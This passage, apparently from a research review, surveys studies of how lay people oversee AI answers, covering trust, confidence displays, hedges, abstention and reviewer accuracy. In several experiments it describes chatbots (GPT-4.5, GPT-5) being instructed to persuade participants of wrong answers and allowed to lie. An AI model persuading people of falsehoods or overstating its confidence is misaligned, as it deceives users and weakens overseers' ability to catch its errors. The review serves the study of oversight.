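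An overseer who reacted like this would reject more of a model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. The studies can't show whether people could tell good forecasts from bad, because participants had to decide whether to use the model before seeing the forecasts that counted.

### The appeal of a small adjustment

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants read that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

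The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts. That rose to 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. Most people who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to.

Dietvorst and colleagues see letting people adjust forecasts as a way to get them to use good models, and participants who could make small changes did forecast more accurately. This is less reassuring for oversight, because a change of two percentiles can't repair a forecast that is off by 17, yet the chance to make one was enough to persuade many people to use the model. In a fourth study, being able to adjust the forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred. An approver who can reword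 a model's letters might likewise feel in control of them while missing substantive errors, and might learn less from the errors that are discovered.

### Four experiments with a persuasive chatbot

Unlike a statistical model, which gives a number, a chatbot can give arguments for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn over several conversations how reliable a chatbot is.

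Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size (the answer is day nine, not day five). The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and in the first two experiments participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Jones and colleagues measured how often people switched to the adviser's answer on this question. Nobody received feedback on it before answering, so the result shows what people had learned from the first four.

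The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the participants were undergraduates. The instructions described the adviser as "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and did not say it was an AI. In one version of Experiment 3, however, participants saw only a one-line hint labelled as coming from an LLM (large language model) assistant. The table shows the share of participants who switched on the last question, by how often the adviser had been right before.

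| Experiment and adviser | Outcome feedback? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
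| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students were told the right answer after every conversation. Those whose adviser had always been right followed it more often than those whose adviser had always been wrong. But even after four wrong answers in a row, 61% changed their minds on the last question after talking to the adviser. They felt unsure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who were not told the right answers, and the adviser's record made no difference.

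In Experiment 3, a harder test, the last question was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. This rules out the explanation that the first two experiments got different results because they drew different kinds of people. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference.

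The 67% who switched matter as much for oversight as the 21%. Everyone who switched accepted a wrong answer, so only 33% of the students who had seen the adviser's perfect record caught the error on this question, compared with 62% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. Switching was still a sensible bet. The study was designed so that two of the four earlier answers these students had felt sure of were wrong, while the adviser was right all four times. Overseers of a good model will often be in this position, because accurate feedback will mostly give them reason to trust the model.

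The one-line hints were much less persuasive than conversations overall (17% against 42%), but with feedback, people also adjusted to how accurate the hints had been. Jones and colleagues conclude that participants may have learned how well the adviser's answer predicted the right one, without developing special trust by talking to it.

### Noticing an error without learning from it

In Experiment 3, students without feedback resisted about half of the chatbot's false arguments. In the first four conversations, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet on the last question, those who had heard only false arguments followed the chatbot as readily as those who had heard only true ones.

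Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Ratings from Experiment 2 fit this explanation, because students had some sense of the difference between a reliable and an unreliable adviser but didn't act on it. When asked how often the adviser had said something incorrect, they gave the adviser that was always wrong 4.0 out of 7 and the one that was always right 3.0.

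The design may also have made learning without feedback unusually hard. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with two of each student's first four answers and disagreed with the other two, and the student was right on exactly two of the four. Students therefore couldn't tell from a disagreement who was wrong. On a subject people know reasonably well, frequent disagreement would be a warning sign. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did learn how good a human adviser was without feedback, for example because some of the advice was wildly off. Those advisers gave dates or simple choices and could not explain away a bad answer.

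Even with feedback, students could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, the adviser that was always wrong was following instructions to mislead students, but they rated this explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as an honest mistake (5.7). An overseer who takes deliberate deception for an honest mistake may watch for the wrong kind of error.

### The same test with human advisers

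Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were US adults recruited online, and all 263 included in the analysis received feedback. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. In about half of their conversations, that answer differed from their own.

Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before participants knew anything about their adviser's record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. The instructions again said only "an advisor", but 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

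A good record helped GPT-5 but not the human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person and so give more weight to its past performance. Or the human advisers may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining right answers badly. When defending a true answer, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

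The last question also gives a rough measure of how well people could tell right advice from wrong, because the adviser was right about half the time. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of participants when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If keeping one's own answer counts as rejecting the advice, the false-alarm rate was 22% and the catch rate was 37%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.4. Human advisers persuaded 65% when right and 33% when wrong, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.8. The gap between right and wrong advice did not differ significantly between GPT-5 and human advisers, so these results don't establish that people see through a person's bad arguments more easily than a chatbot's.

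Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that true answers had an advantage over false ones mainly when people felt confident. They used data from first and last questions, where the effect of the adviser's record could be separated from the effect of its current answer being true. Among people who started out correct, chatbots persuaded an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But confidence is an unreliable defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

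These experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people as effectively as possible and allowed them to lie. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and had all five conversations in one session. An ordinary chatbot, however, gives its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, which may make it more convincing. The experiments also did not test whether people would trust GPT-5 over a physicist.

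### When an AI corrects an expert

Two studies from Colorado State University reverse the roles, so that the expert errs and the AI catches the mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people act as students planning courses with an academic adviser. In half the sessions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, found it by asking an AI assistant, or had it pointed out by an AI monitoring the session. Every session ended with a valid schedule.

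Participants trusted the adviser less after the mistake, even though it did no harm. Without any AI, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 after a session without errors and 64 after one with errors. When the adviser used the AI assistant to check, the ratings were 83 and 67. Trust in the AI did not change significantly, although it had caught the error.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then ran a medical version, in which 166 people watched a video of an ultrasound scan for blood clots and imagined being the patient. In some videos, the technician made two errors, such as losing sight of the vein, and corrected both. In the pooled data from the two studies, errors lowered overall trust in the human expert from 79 to 68, while trust in the AI again barely changed.

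These results show who loses people's trust when an expert errs, but not how people respond to an AI's errors, because the AI was a scripted simulation that never made one. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether trust dropped more in the human than in the AI, and they collected only ratings and stated intentions. Participants knew which contributions came from the AI but could not check its corrections.

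That last feature is a concern for lay oversight. If the AI had "corrected" a technician whose scan was fine, the patient would still have seen an AI point out a problem and a technician redo the work, and would presumably have trusted the technician less. Neither study tested this, but if people take an AI's correction as proof that the expert was wrong, mistaken corrections would lead them to distrust experts who were right.

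### Why lay overseers seldom see the errors

The findings may differ because people could see the adviser's errors in some studies but not in others. In the forecasting studies, people saw the correct value beside each of the model's forecasts. In the advising and ultrasound studies, the AI or a reference book exposed the expert's mistakes. Trust in the adviser fell in both cases. In the chatbot experiments, nobody revealed the right answers, and people didn't lose trust in a chatbot that was constantly wrong. Aversion of the kind that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found therefore seems to require a visible error, and they expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose mistakes go unseen. People can also be averse to algorithms without having seen any errors, as the medical vignettes showed.

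The chatbot experiments also suggest that trust starts high and falls with bad experience, rather than building up slowly. GPT-5 persuaded most people in the first conversation, so a good record could do little to increase their trust. If new users start out equally trusting, they most need evidence of the AI's failures.

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why such evidence is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's advice on the covering letter, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

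The three kinds of lay overseer face different versions of this problem. A user lives with the consequences of the advice, so she may eventually find out that it was bad. An approver often doesn't find out about an error, because a customer who receives a wrong letter may complain to another department or not at all. A rater typically scores a reply and moves on to the next one.

Any feedback that arrives is likely to be one-sided. A clerk could learn about some of the serious errors she misses, since someone may notice them after she approves the letter. But she would almost never learn about her false alarms, because when she rejects a correct letter and writes her own, nobody is likely to tell her that the first one was fine.

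Better models make the problem worse in one respect, because their overseers see errors less often. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and its overseer learns the truth about one answer in ten, she will see an error about once in every 200 answers. She may see only successes for weeks, and that experience left students in Experiment 3 most open to a wrong answer.

### Test items with known answers

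If feedback doesn't arise naturally, an organisation can create it by mixing test items into an overseer's ordinary work. The items would be AI answers that experts have already graded, some right and some wrong. The overseer would accept or reject each one without knowing it was a test, then learn immediately whether she was right. An expert would grade each item only once, and the organisation could show it to many overseers, which would be much cheaper than having experts check every answer.

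Because the organisation knows which test answers are wrong, it could also use them to calculate each overseer's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which it can't do from ordinary work. It would need many test items for precise estimates. If an overseer catches 10 of 20 wrong answers, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

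The mix of right and wrong test items matters because people learn from it how often to expect an error. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time in real work, but half the test answers are wrong. If the stakes are equal, an overseer should need evidence 19 times as strong to reject an answer in real work as to reject one on the test. If she adapted to the test, she would reject far too many good answers. Using the true error rate would avoid this, but she would see only one wrong answer in every 20. A compromise would be to include extra errors and tell her how common errors really are, though people may find it hard to ignore what they have just experienced.

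The test errors should also resemble the model's own. Invented errors may be easier to spot than a fluent mistake like the wrong traffic law in ChatGPT-4o's answer, so real answers that experts later found to be wrong would make better test items. An organisation would have to keep collecting such answers, since a new version of the model may make different mistakes.

### Whether the lesson carries over

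The chatbot experiments provide some evidence that people apply what they learn from feedback to a new question. Students in Experiment 3 had to decide whether to follow the adviser on the last question without knowing the right answer, and what they had learned about the adviser strongly affected their decision. But the new question came from the same set as the earlier ones and followed within minutes. The advisers had also been either always right or always wrong, which is much easier to learn than the uneven reliability of a real model.

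Moreover, participants mainly carried over a general level of trust. In Experiment 1, students who had received feedback on four questions still followed the adviser on the last one at least as often when it was wrong (82%) as when it was right (76%). In signal detection terms, feedback on a source's record shifts the overseer's criterion. To increase her sensitivity, feedback would probably have to explain what was wrong with an answer and how she could have noticed. Jones and colleagues gave participants only the correct answer, so their experiments don't show whether fuller explanations would work.

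A general level of trust in a model can mislead an overseer when the model is better at some tasks than others. Questions with known answers are those experts agree on, and a model may do better on them because its training data covered them well. An overseer who learned from such questions that the model was right 95% of the time might trust it just as much on an unusual case with no reliable answer, where it may be less accurate.

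One way to limit this would be to group the test items by type and give feedback on each group, so that an approver might learn that the model summarises complaints well but often misstates refund rules. Another would be to include cases that had no clear answer at the time but have since been resolved, such as a diagnosis that a later scan confirmed or a forecast whose date has passed. These are closer to the hard questions an overseer faces, although someone has to wait for the outcome. Some questions, such as whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, may never have an agreed answer to test against, and the model's record on diagnoses or refund rules would be a poor guide to how far to trust it on them.

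## Whether confidence displays and explanations help people spot errors

If overseers can't learn from experience how far to trust a model, developers could show them how likely each answer is to be right. The three views predict different results. If lay people defer to AI because it sounds confident, signs of doubt should help them catch errors. If they are already wary of machines, such signs may mostly make them reject good answers. If they compare the AI's ability with the alternative, they should follow it when its confidence is high and rely on themselves when it is low. This helps only if they judge better than the AI in the low-confidence cases.

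### How a model's confidence reaches a user

A chatbot's interface can show the model's confidence as a percentage or colour the words with the lowest confidence. The answer itself can include a hedge, the page can carry a general warning, or the model can decline to answer. Without any of these, users can judge the model's confidence only by the tone of its answer. Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…", but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

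A percentage is informative only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with its accuracy. Suppose a model marks 100 answers as 90% sure. If it is well calibrated, 90 of them are right, and a user who accepts them all accepts 10 errors. If only 70 are right, she accepts 30 errors while expecting 10. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

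expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example there is one group with a gap of 0.20, so the error is 0.20.

To help people find errors, a display has to show higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that marks every answer as 80% sure and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its display can't show which 20 answers in 100 are wrong. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

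### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared language models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then asked 301 US adults to judge how likely the answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, knowing that they came from a language model but not seeing its calculated confidence.

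In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the AUCs for people's judgements were only 0.59 to 0.60. On the usual signal detection assumptions, this means a sensitivity of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The models therefore had information about their errors that their explanations did not convey. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

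The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC did not differ meaningfully between long explanations (0.54) and replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" (0.57). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

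### Saying "I'm not sure"

People respond to hedges, sometimes strongly. In the simulated trivia task of *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Even small differences in wording had large effects. Participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although few writers would intend such a difference.

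Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on real chatbot answers. They asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from "AI system A", lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

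First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised users' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who never saw the AI's answers were 74.2% accurate, about the same as the first-person group, and 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

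| What participants saw | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who is correct when the AI is wrong must have rejected its answer, so the last column gives the catch rate for people who saw AI answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the catch rate from 44% to 52% and the false-alarm rate from 8% to 11%. Sensitivity was about 1.3 with or without the hedge, so the hedge mainly made people more willing to reject answers, whether right or wrong. It could hardly have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had placed hedges at random.

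Yet this group also did better on unhedged answers than the no-hedge group, whose sensitivity was about 0.8. Seeing the AI sometimes express doubt may have made people check its answers more carefully in general. This comparison is exploratory, and the effect might fade as people get used to the hedges.

The AI's help lowered people's accuracy in this study because half its answers were wrong. Compared with having no AI, unhedged answers raised accuracy by about 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 32 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have improved accuracy overall if fewer than about a quarter of its answers had been wrong.

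### Percentages and highlighted words

People also respond to numerical confidence scores. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to use the one from a specialised, well-calibrated classifier. Some also saw how many times out of 10 the classifier was right about similar people.

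People who saw these scores relied on the model more when its confidence was high, especially above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The scores therefore improved trust calibration, meaning that people's trust followed the model's reliability more closely, but they did not make the final predictions significantly more accurate.

A single score may not suit a chatbot's answer, which can mix well-known facts with guesses. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a small version of GPT-4o. Half the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no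 uncertainty information.

None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of checking elsewhere. Highlighting is also likely to miss some errors, because each word's score reflects the probability the model assigned to it, so a false claim in predictable wording may not be highlighted.

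In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty and when its advice was correct, but displayed certainty had the larger effect (partial eta squared of 0.12 compared with 0.03). If a model is often certain and wrong, displaying its certainty could make people more confident in its mistakes.

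### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Zhang and colleagues' participants gained little from the confidence scores because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Low confidence correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, but the model was still more accurate than participants at every confidence level, so someone who looked only at the score would have done best by always accepting the model's prediction.

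Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem with hedges. In a simulation, they selected cases from their second experiment where an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. In these cases, people's judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

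So a user with no other source of help may gain little from learning that an answer is doubtful. But an approver who can pass a doubtful letter to a specialist doesn't need to know the right answer herself, and neither does a patient who can take a doubtful reply to a doctor. A good confidence display could then improve the outcome even if lay people's own answers were no more accurate. None of these experiments gave people an expert to turn to.

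### Explanations and sources

Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from explanations that showed how much each detail had contributed to the income prediction. Only nine people took part in that test, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the skin diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues, written explanations came with larger gains from right advice and larger losses from wrong advice.

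A small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. Participants read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

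Sources may help more, because they let people check a claim against something other than the model's account. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect ones. It also cites evidence, contrary to what Villavicencio and colleagues found, that highlighting uncertain words can reduce over-reliance, though people often take longer.

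People given a list of links may not read them. Some participants in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study seem to have treated the links' titles as confirmation, and one assumed the AI was right if a title gave the same answer.

### Telling people about a model's weaknesses

Developers could also explain a model's limitations before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people from a representative UK sample. Each participant judged 15 skin lesion classifications made by a specialised image model rather than a chatbot. Each classification came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the model was on that image, and a map of the image areas that influenced the classification.

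Each group got a different introduction to the system. One saw no example predictions, and others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

Surprisingly, the group that saw this warning trusted individual predictions more than the group that saw no examples (0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). The warning may not have caused the increase, because trust was not significantly different among people who saw the same kinds of examples without it. Perhaps the fuller introduction made the system seem more familiar or its developers more honest.

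Ventura and colleagues report that the disclosure had a small effect on trust calibration, but only for some measures of the model's performance. Which set of cases people saw had a much larger effect. Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising since nobody told them which predictions were right. They rated their trust but did not accept or reject predictions, so the study can't show whether the disclosure would have helped them catch more errors.

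### Withholding some answers

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose a model would get 20 of 100 answers wrong, but it withholds the 20 answers it is least sure of, half of which are wrong. The remaining 80 contain 10 errors, so the error rate falls from one in five to one in eight before a lay person checks anything. But the user still has to answer the other 20 questions some other way.

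*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested how people treat an AI's advice when it sometimes withholds advice. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as how to manage debt, with advice written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and then received no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

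| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made people who felt expert more willing to follow it. Willingness fell among everyone else, but not by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the two groups' responses was significant. How expert people felt predicted their response, but their accuracy before seeing advice did not.

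Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tired people who felt expert, because they had to keep weighing it against their own opinions. Those people reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase. A follow-up analysis of cases where their first answer was wrong suggests that withholding some advice kept them from becoming less willing to accept the AI's recommendations. There was no sign that it made them more confident in those recommendations.

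Because all the advice was sound, these results show how willing people were to take good advice, not whether they could spot errors. The researchers also chose at random when to withhold advice, so people couldn't tell from its absence which questions were hard. People might respond differently to a real system that withheld its least reliable answers, particularly if they learned that the answers it did give were usually right.

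### Making people think before they accept

Some designs force people to think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the three designs, people had to:

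- click a button to see the AI's suggestion
- choose an answer first and then decide whether to change it
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The comparison groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, these groups followed it 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. With forced thinking, people followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People without any AI help chose correctly on the same meals 49% of the time, so forced thinking recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

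Forced thinking also made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals (57% with it, 56% without). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on meals with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop could be chance. If it were real, the same design would lower overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points with a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, because people would lose more from doubting correct suggestions than they gained from catching wrong ones. It could still be worthwhile if missed errors did much more harm than false alarms.

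People rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better on the cases it got wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might reject the safer design. Forced thinking helped everyone find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at making the whole replacement correctly.

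Making people think before they accept an AI's answer helps most when they already know something relevant. Most adults know something about which foods are high in carbohydrates, but a 30-second wait would not have helped the HealthTap reader, who lacked the medical knowledge to judge the answer.

### Confidence on the questions that matter

A confidence display helps a lay person only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy on the questions that matter to her, and good average calibration doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers as 90% sure, 900 about common problems and 100 about rare ones. If it gets 93% of the common ones right and 63% of the rare ones, it is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. But someone with a rare problem faces a 37% chance of error while the display suggests 10%, and she may not know that her problem is rare.

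The way a system obtains its confidence score also matters. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model how sure it is tends to be less accurate than calculating confidence from its internal probabilities. They suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce text that supports it. The title of a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), points to the same problem. Self-reported confidence would be least useful when a model is committed to a wrong answer, which is when a lay overseer most needs a warning.

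*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that standard calibration measures miss many failures, especially when models act as agents and must repeatedly decide whether to act, check their work or ask for help. Even an accurate confidence score for each step could mislead an approver who sees only the finished job. A ten-step job will be entirely right only about 35% of the time if each step has an independent 90% chance of being right and no later step corrects an earlier mistake.

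Developers could test calibration separately for each type of question and show a confidence percentage only for the types where the AI proves well calibrated. These tests require questions with known answers, ideally ones that people really ask. For questions without an agreed answer, it would be better to show no percentage.

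## What a lay reviewer adds when a model is in use

Most of the experiments described so far test whether an AI improves people's answers. An organisation that already uses a model needs to know whether people improve the model's answers, which is a harder test to pass. A clerk may write better letters with a model's help, but the letters she sends may still contain more mistakes than the model's drafts did.

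### How good a reviewer has to be

Take a yes-or-no question where the reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or replaces it with the opposite one. Call the AI's accuracy a, the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer accepted its answer, or if the AI was wrong and she rejected it:

reviewed accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a leaves (1 − a)c − af, which is the errors she corrects minus the right answers she spoils. Review therefore beats the AI alone only if

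c ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. The table's last column shows how few right answers a reviewer can reject before she does more harm than good, if she catches half of the wrong ones.

| AI accuracy | c ÷ f must exceed | Highest false-alarm rate if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 83.3% | 5 | 10% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
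| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

A reviewer whose catch rate is slightly above her false-alarm rate improves the set of answers she lets through. A gap that small isn't enough here, because rejecting an answer also changes it, and most of the answers she could change were right.

The formula weights all mistakes equally. If leaving a wrong answer in place does 100 times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the reviewer of a 99% accurate AI needs a ratio of only about 1.

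The lay people who judged moles in Xu and colleagues' study did not reach the required ratio of 5. With the AI's help they were right about nine times out of 12 (75.8%), while copying the AI every time would have made them right ten times (83.3%). So they must have rejected at least 9% of the AI's right answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. If they would have done equally well without help on the images the AI got right and the ones it got wrong, the changes in accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured imply a catch rate of about 53% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which is a ratio of about 2.7.

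These people could somewhat tell good answers from bad ones, but they still made the results worse than the AI's own. The same was true in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Assuming each question had two possible answers, people's final answers there were right about 73% of the time, compared with 77% for the AI.

### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, giving 370 effects. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the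 systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly describe people reviewing advice.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two crowdworker experiments in the review, run with the same procedure, show that lay reviewers can lower or raise an AI's accuracy. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, or 63%.

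Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, lay reviewers can be effective on tasks that ordinary people do well, but people mostly consult chatbots about things they do badly.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance when people chose between set options (−0.27) but not when they created something, such as text or an image (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). An approver who rewrites a model's draft may therefore add more than one who only accepts or rejects it. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

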